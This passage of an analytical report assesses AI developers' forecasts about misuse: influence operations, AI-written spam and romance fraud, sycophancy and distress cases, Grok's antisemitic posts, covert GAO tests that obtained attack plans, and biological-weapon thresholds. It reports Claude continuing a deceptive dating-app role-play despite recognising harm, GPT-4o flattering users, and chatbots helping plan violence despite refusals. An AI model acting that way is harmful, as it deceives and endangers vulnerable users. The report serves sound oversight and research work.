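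The people behind these operations were as varied as the 2023 forecast suggested. They included Iranian state propaganda bodies, staff of Russian state media, and a man in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts. His program produced invented news in batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image prompts, and he wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". There were also commercial propagandists. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, taking different political sides for different audiences. An Istanbul technology company sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts for manipulating Malaysian elections.

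Even the predicted chatbots have appeared. A network that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate him, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the contacts realised they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

Most misuse was more ordinary. OpenAI observed in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Anthropic found the same in Russian state media, where newsrooms that already had editors and audiences used Claude for sub-editing.

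The prediction that propaganda would become harder to discover has held up less well. Investigators still caught operations through repetition, such as when the French agency's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. AI companies can also detect propagandists who use their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company started with some AI-generated social media posts and traced them to a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the think tank's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. But the known cases include only campaigns that somebody discovered, so they cannot show how many now escape notice.

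### How far the propaganda travelled

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure published by the Brookings Institution. Category One is the narrowest. The table shows the ratings in Anthropic's September report and in three OpenAI reports from 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and the August report on the fake think tank.

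| Category | Where the content spread | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One | A single platform | Posts praising a Kenyan minister; two Chinese campaigns about US technology and trade policy |
| Two | Several platforms, with no sign of an outside audience | The French agency's news sites; the Malaysian election platform; the Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state bodies; fake news in Bangladesh; a campaign for officials of the United Arab Emirates; the Russian network Rybar; the fake think tank |
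| Four | Established news media | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic; a defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina; pro-Russian articles on African news sites |
| Five and Six | Wider still | None |

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic had stopped several operations before they could build an audience, which may partly explain their low reach. This doesn't explain the Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June report, whose posts had already appeared on X and drawn almost no response.

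All three operations that reached Category Four did so through articles or broadcasts, while the short comments written for Kenya and the United States went almost unnoticed. These cases therefore give little support to OpenAI's 2022 suspicion that short posts might be the greater risk, though OpenAI was right that limits on length did not work.

A small natural experiment suggests why reach varies so much. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers had over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers had 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and the gap in views was several times larger than the gap in followers, so something else must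 also have helped. Still, the same model wrote all six from the same instructions, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

Language models made propaganda cheaper to produce, as Goldstein and colleagues expected, but did much less to help it reach people. Most of the operations that did reach an audience relied on a radio station, a news site or an account that people already followed.

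### Elections and changed opinions

The developers' reports do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Anthropic traced fabricated claims about Moldova's president to a former editor of a Russian state outlet, who spread them before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to material published by Russian state media, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy read on air. Neither the view count nor the broadcast shows how many votes changed, if any.

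The 2024 elections were the first large test outside the companies' own records. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI. The study tests the 2023 forecast only indirectly, because the forecast was about text and deepfakes are images, video and audio. It also covers only cases that somebody noticed. Still, it is evidence against the fear that AI would flood elections with a new kind of deception.

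Experiments on people who are already paying attention to a model have had more worrying results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This supports the prediction that messages would become more persuasive, but it does not show that covert campaigns have become more effective. People in an experiment have agreed to take part, whereas a propagandist must first get a stranger's attention, so the experiment's strong results are compatible with the weak results in the developers' reports. If propagandists found a reliable way to draw people into long conversations, the small audiences of past campaigns would be poor evidence about future ones.

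### Spam and fraud

Fraudsters have already found ways to misuse language models. OpenAI had listed spam and phishing among the misuses of GPT-2 it feared, but it then paid particular attention to influence operations. Fraud received much less research, which may have been the more serious omission.

The clearest case of spam is AkiraBot, a program that sent advertisements through the contact forms and chat boxes of websites. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne reported in April 2025 that AkiraBot had reached about 80,000 sites, and that it had used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each one, which helped it get past spam filters. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that varied wording would make propaganda harder to detect, and it had the same effect on this spam. The activity went unnoticed for four months, and OpenAI cut off the spammers' access only after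 the researchers told the company about them. OpenAI's confidence in 2022 that it could detect and respond to misuse looks too strong about detection, at least in this case.

The developers' reports soon covered scams regularly. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a probable "task scam" from Cambodia, in which victims pay for access to earnings that do not exist. That August, Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that sold synthetic identities.

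In February 2026 OpenAI described a romance scam whose operators, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency. They aimed the advertisements at Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where human operators using ChatGPT pressed him to pay for a series of "missions". They blocked him once he had sent as much as he could. OpenAI estimated that the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims to be making thousands of dollars a day.

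There is better evidence from outside the company for a second scam, in which fake lawyers offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier frauds. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers had impersonated issued public warnings. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages with their targets. They could have hired translators instead, so AI caused only part of the resulting loss, and nobody has measured how much.

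The largest documented case is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a Chinese studio, which advertised its service as entirely human and charged users in-app coins to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters, all played by Claude, talking with at least 25,000 real people. Claude exchanged about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 90 per person. The studio also paid real people to handle video calls, about one for every three AI characters.

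Claude stayed in character rather than refusing in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing within a single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but continued anyway.

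The network resembles the personal chatbots in the 2023 forecast, except that it was meant to make money. Chatbots suit fraud better than propaganda because a scammer can profit from one lonely person and, unlike most propagandists, doesn't need to persuade thousands. Anthropic's figures cover how many people the network reached but not how much money they lost.

### Misuse that developers do not see

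These cases include only misuse that developers detected on their own services. In October 2025 a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Within weeks the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports described many such operations, which together involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models that the operators ran on their own computers. OpenAI learned of this only because the user returned to have some documents edited.

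The companies often depend on tips to find misuse, even on their own services. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a warning from OpenAI, and the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. OpenAI's inquiry into the African news articles began with a lead from Meta. Once an operation is live, Anthropic can no longer observe it and relies on public sources to estimate its effects.

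The number of reported cases can rise over time even if misuse does not, because developers may detect a larger share of it. If 100 operations use a model each year and the developer detects 10% of them one year and 30% the next, its reports will show three times as many cases. The published cases are also not a random sample, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. This selection should make the average case look more serious than it is, which strengthens the finding that most influence operations reached few people. It also makes any estimate of how common misuse is less reliable.

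The companies also have an interest in how they report these cases, because a disrupted operation with a tiny audience makes their safeguards look good. In its June report, OpenAI stressed the significance of a Chinese campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI itself needs, even though it had found that hardly anyone engaged with the campaign. Outsiders can check the low engagement from public posts, but they have no similar way to check what the companies missed.

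### Separate scores for kind, timing and scale

Clark judged that the GPT-2 team was right about the kinds of misuse but poor on timing and scale, which is a reason to score kind, timing and scale separately here too. Where OpenAI made no explicit prediction, the scores in the table are based on what the company's preparations implied.

| Claim | Kind of misuse | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
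| Political disinformation would be a leading misuse of GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020 to 2022) | Partly borne out: it occurred, but other misuse was more common than expected | Cannot be resolved: OpenAI gave no date | Pessimistic: known campaigns have mostly had small audiences |
| Language models will be useful for influence operations (Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) | Borne out | Borne out by 2024, though the authors gave no date | Borne out for the amount of text; cannot be resolved for changed opinions |
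| People could use models for spam and phishing (OpenAI, 2019) | Borne out | Pessimistic: large known cases came years later, with stronger models | Cannot be resolved: OpenAI gave no figure |
| Spam and abusive role-play needed less preparation than disinformation (OpenAI, 2020 to 2022) | Optimistic: OpenAI failed to foresee some of it | Optimistic: it appeared within two years | Optimistic: it was more common than OpenAI expected |

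Both safeguard claims were too optimistic. Limits on output length did little to reduce violations, and OpenAI missed AkiraBot's large and repetitive abuse of its service for months. The second claim is still rated "partly borne out" because OpenAI detected hundreds of other abusers.

OpenAI was too pessimistic about disinformation and too optimistic about spam. Both errors came from giving too much of its limited attention to the misuse that researchers and journalists were already discussing. If it had been too relaxed about misuse in general, it would have underestimated both.

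## Claims that chatbots were safe to release, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot can harm the person using it even when nobody is using it for propaganda or fraud. Between 2023 and 2026, developers released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, usually with some reassurance about the risks. Where a reassurance proved wrong, it matters whether nobody had foreseen the harm, the developer had foreseen it but given it too little weight, or the developer had been warned and released the product anyway.

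### The GPT-4 system card

In its *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, OpenAI listed twelve areas of risk. They included false statements, hate speech, disinformation, weapons, cyberattacks, competition between AI developers, and overreliance (trusting the model too much). More than 50 outside experts helped test the model. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

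OpenAI claimed only that GPT-4 was safer than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a public set of sentence fragments used to test for toxic language, GPT-4 gave toxic responses 0.73% of the time, down from 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the 82% is relative to GPT-3.5. For every 100 disallowed requests that GPT-3.5 answered, GPT-4 would still answer about 18. The figure is also a poor guide to whether a user who keeps trying will succeed. If a model answered only 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real users can improve on those odds by learning from each refusal.

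OpenAI called its safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases", published two jailbreaks that worked on the released model, and wrote that more capable models would need extremely reliable protection. Tests by US government investigators in 2026, described below, support that assessment.

OpenAI also judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested only earlier versions, and OpenAI conceded that a reliable judgement would require testing the final one. Later evidence favours the claim, since the newer GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of such tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

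### Forecasts about racing between companies

OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would intensify competition between developers and lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work first. It also recruited forecasters with strong records in competitions and asked them how changes to the launch would affect measurable signs of racing between developers. They predicted that either delaying the launch another six months or publicizing it less than GPT-3's would reduce racing.

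OpenAI launched without the further delay. The forecasters had predicted the effect of a delay, not whether it would be worthwhile, so OpenAI could accept their prediction and still think that the benefits of releasing GPT-4 outweighed those of waiting. OpenAI did not publish the forecasters' probabilities, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had waited, so there is no way to tell whether the prediction was correct.

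In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had registered numerical predictions of GPT-4's results on a coding test before training finished. Most of these predictions were accurate, but OpenAI made no comparable prediction about harm.

### Early signs of emotional attachment

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) that people might depend on chatbots emotionally. They imagined an anxious user who asks for therapy and a chatbot that falsely claims to be a qualified therapist. They did not know how likely such harm was and called for further analysis.

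OpenAI cited their work in the GPT-4 system card and urged companies building on GPT-4 to consider how changes in the model's "style, tone, or perceived personality" might affect users. In a footnote, it said that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can get worse as models grow.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, could hold a spoken conversation and respond about as quickly as a person. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI reported that some early users had spoken as if they had a bond with the model, including one who said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these instances "appear benign", but that it needed to investigate how such effects developed over longer periods. It added that a model's ability to remember personal details could encourage dependence.

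This was a reasonable reading of a few remarks, but OpenAI's release process gave the risk of emotional reliance little weight. The model's overall rating of "medium" covered only cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously, so no evidence about emotional reliance could have changed it. OpenAI followed up with research, including *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), but later said it had not made this research part of its pre-release checks.

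OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reported finding no "significant increase in safety risk" compared with existing models. Such a comparison can be accurate and still reassure people too much, because the new model may share any dangers that tests missed in the old ones.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated version, finishing the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

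OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's excessive attention to short-term feedback and did not mention any doubts before the launch. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to favor those that score well. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give, and users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

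The May account also describes the evidence OpenAI had before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off; some worried about its tone and style |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

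Some testers had a poor subjective impression of an OpenAI update that had done well in tests. OpenAI released it anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial provided almost no evidence of whether the update had improved the model or merely made it more flattering, because people tend to enjoy flattery and would probably have liked the update either way. The testers' unease was better evidence, but none of them had explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI has not disclosed how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

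The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust test results over the testers' judgment. The lack of a test for sycophancy seems worse, because OpenAI had named the problem in 2023 and its staff had been discussing it in relation to GPT-4o "for a while". A test could have measured what the testers only vaguely felt. The company underrated a risk it had foreseen and overrode a warning, though a weak one.

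OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it had not announced it. It later promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative. It also said that use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown over the previous year and had not been a primary focus for the company.

### Users in distress

The withdrawal restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but it remained unclear whether that version was safe for vulnerable people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market. He died two weeks before the flattering update, so the suit concerns versions that OpenAI had not withdrawn. Seven more suits followed in November, some from bereaved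 families and others from people who say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. No court had ruled on these allegations by the end of 2025, and they are not evidence that ChatGPT caused the harm.

A week after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company announced new protections. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to strengthen protections for teenagers and to send some conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which applied safety guidelines more consistently.

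In October, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were affected, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The user counts in the last column are calculated from the 500 million weekly users the company had reported in April.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number per 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
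| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its detection methods produce false positives. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any population this large will include people in crisis, and they may be especially likely to seek out a chatbot. The figures do show that emotional attachment extended beyond a few testers.

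OpenAI claimed that its October update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. In more than 1,000 test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time after the update, up from 27%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the earlier version failed far less often in ordinary use than in the test. OpenAI also wrote the standard and ran the tests. Clinicians it recruited found fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

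OpenAI did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models until fourteen months after it had raised the subject in the GPT-4o card. It acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had launched GPT-5 in August while still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. OpenAI's promise in May to block launches over behavioural problems was of limited use without good tests to detect them.

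The replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 also confirmed OpenAI's 2023 warning about changes of personality. Some users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed what they wrote. One user compared the new model to "meeting a new person". Another had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that he existed only in GPT-4o. The study is evidence that some users were deeply attached, but it can't establish how common this was, because protesters are not typical users.

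### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to withdraw a reassurance even faster. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. On 4 July Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly".

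Four days later Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised. It said a code change had caused Grok to imitate other users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The instructions at fault were to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

The promised safeguards failed within two months, though the two incidents had different causes. The risk was already known, since OpenAI had listed hate speech among GPT-4's dangers in 2023 and shown that instructions giving the model a persona were among the most effective ways to get past its safeguards. xAI had even more reason to be careful, because the May incident had also begun with a change to Grok's instructions. The company underrated a foreseen risk, but there is no public evidence that it overrode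 an internal warning about the July change.

### Covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. The developers did not know about the tests. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators assigned two chatbots to a scenario with mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots' safeguards responded in some way, such as by refusing requests, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours. The GAO released its report in November but withheld the investigators' prompts and methods.

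The GAO judged the plans "largely viable" after research and consultations with experts. The investigators had used outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) noted errors in the chatbots' answers, including inaccurate maps. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had helped the investigators more than an ordinary internet search would have. The GAO had not made that comparison, so its tests are evidence about whether the safeguards could stop determined users, but not about how much danger the chatbots added.

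The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare chatbots. But if the attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be one in 10,000. In an interview cited in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of the GAO concluded that the products were "not fully in the control" of their companies.

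OpenAI replied that the investigators had used an older version of ChatGPT, as Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) reported. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, told the GAO that it had improved "every layer" of its technology since the tests, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Both replies may be true, but a developer can almost always say that its model has changed since it was tested, because audits take months to publish and developers update their models often.

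As evidence, OpenAI sent the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. The GAO did not independently verify this result. The method also favours the new model, because it only repeats old requests, while an investigator who is refused will try something else.

Other testers found that some users might get help with violence without much persistence. In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests using accounts that posed as teenagers planning violence. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, eight of ten chatbots gave assistance and one actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

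These results contradict few of the developers' explicit claims, because developers usually write that they have strengthened their safeguards, not that the safeguards will hold. The next section considers their safeguards against biological weapons, where a failure could be far worse.

### Foreseen, underrated or overridden

Each of these harms was at least partly foreseen. The way OpenAI's separate training changes combined in April 2025 came closest to a surprise, but the sycophancy they produced was a known danger.

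| Claim | Verdict | Direction of error | Had anyone foreseen the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's safeguards were "brittle in some cases" (March 2023) | Borne out | None | Yes, OpenAI had |
| GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources (March 2023) | Borne out | None | Not applicable |
| A longer delay would reduce racing (OpenAI's forecasters, March 2023) | Cannot be resolved | None | Yes, but OpenAI chose not to delay further |
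| Early signs of attachment to GPT-4o "appear benign" (August 2024) | Partly borne out: the first cases may have been harmless, but strong attachment became widespread | Optimistic | Yes, but OpenAI underrated it |
| The GPT-4o update would be "fairly subtle" (OpenAI's expectation, April 2025) | Not borne out | Optimistic | Yes, but OpenAI underrated it and overrode a vague warning |
| Review and monitoring would prevent another Grok incident (implied by xAI, May 2025) | Not borne out | Optimistic | Yes, but xAI underrated it |

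All three errors were underestimates of risk, but failed reassurances are also the ones that make news. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and is known to have withdrawn only the April update.

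## Biological weapons forecasts and threshold decisions, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the US Senate a forecast about biological weapons that, unlike most developers' warnings, gave a timeframe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge behind a biological attack that people cannot get from Google or textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he reported that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the models of two to three years later, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply "all the missing pieces", "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

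In the part of his spoken testimony that Fox News quoted, Amodei described the same risk without the condition and added that such systems would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. The written version is fairer to score because it contains his full claim.

Even the written forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Amodei predicted a capability, so the lack of an attack does not refute him. He also gave no number for "substantial" and did not say whose guardrails he meant. Anthropic had already added guardrails to its own model, but he warned that other developers might not, and that attackers could steal a model or adapt one that anybody can download. The best test is therefore what models with their guardrails switched off could do between July 2025 and July 2026, when his forecast period ended.

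### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

When Amodei testified, there was little public evidence on whether AI helped people more than the internet already did. Researchers call this extra help uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an attempt to measure it. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

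On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

That last statement depends on OpenAI's statistical method. OpenAI compared the groups separately on each measure and task, and every added comparison raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. To account for this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, there could be as many as 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested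 only total accuracy, without the correction.

Commentators therefore interpreted the trial differently. Some called the added risk negligible, while DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) found some reason for caution. The correction for multiple comparisons is standard practice, and it guards against picking out one favourable measure afterwards. But OpenAI meant the trial to work as an alarm, and it acknowledged that missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects. It is decent evidence that GPT-4 did not transform anyone's abilities, but it does almost nothing to rule out a smaller effect.

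The larger gain among experts is also hard to interpret, because they may have gained more due to their knowledge or due to the model they used. OpenAI gave them a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

The trial's participants did no laboratory work. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Because bioterrorism has still been rare, the company reasoned that the main obstacles were probably expertise and laboratory access.

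### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

By February 2025, OpenAI thought the danger was much closer. It wrote in the system card for its Deep Research tool that several tests showed its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. This would meet its "High" threshold, which it expected models to cross in the near future.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution and treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as "High" in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

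The argument for acting on so little evidence is that the harm could be severe. Anthropic's red team, which tests its models for dangers, singles out biology partly because a virus could spread far beyond an attacker's target. The developers' tests had also become less useful for ruling out danger, because models were beating experts on written biology questions and nobody knew how much this would help a beginner in a laboratory.

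Anthropic has since written that Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of its 2025 models, were "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This judgment doesn't show that the precaution was needless, because the precaution was directed at novices trying to recreate known weapons.

### Known and novel weapons

In 2026 Anthropic's thresholds separated help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 (CB-2, the higher threshold). According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that this model had "likely crossed" CB-1 because it could save even experts substantial time. This judgement was more than a precaution, because Anthropic now thought the model more likely than not had the dangerous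 capability.

Anthropic's decisions about the higher threshold are more contentious. CB-2 originally applied to a model that could "significantly help" such attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had changed the criterion to a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models might give these attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

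Under the earlier wording, it is hard to see how a model that might give attackers significant uplift could be clearly below a threshold of significant help. Anthropic's ruling may well be correct under the new definition, which is the one that counts under the scoring rule used here. But because the definition changed, the company did not have to say that its models might have crossed its most serious biological threshold. The ruling did not lead Anthropic to abandon its precautions. thezvi, who accuses it of moving the goalposts, also says that it placed "draconian" filters on biology. The Next Web notes, however, that it loosened the biological safeguards on one public model during the year.

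Anthropic also published probabilities for novel weapons, which developers rarely do. According to thezvi, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. Ten such groups would bring the total to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of overall estimates thezvi cites.

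He considers several of these figures too low, given how many states have tried to build biological weapons and how often laboratories have had accidents. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as a high estimate when every step is so uncertain. The disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon by observation, because even if the true risk were 1 in 50, there would be a 98% chance of a decade without such a catastrophe.

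### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the 2025 decisions came in February 2026, when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports a randomised trial of people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants tried to complete five hands-on tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment, materials and safety training, but no instructions. Seventy-six could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous answers.

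The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference consistent with chance.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. When the task was growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Almost every intermediate step that the researchers tracked was reached by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers chose this analysis after the main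 result proved uninformative, which is another reason to treat the estimate cautiously.

The researchers sized the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The outside specialists and forecasters surveyed by the researchers had predicted 12% and 27%, so they also overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help them.

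Several findings may help explain why strong test scores did not carry over to the laboratory. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

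The trial included Claude Opus 4, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of Anthropic's first precaution. It suggests that unfiltered access to Opus 4 and rival models would not have turned many novices into capable virologists. This does not show that the precaution was too pessimistic, since Anthropic could not have known the result nine months in advance and the interval still includes a substantial effect. The average may also be the wrong measure of the risk. thezvi is not much troubled by a 1.4-fold gain and worries more that AI might let a few people do something they could not otherwise have done at all. Hong and colleagues found no subgroup that benefited unusually, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task.

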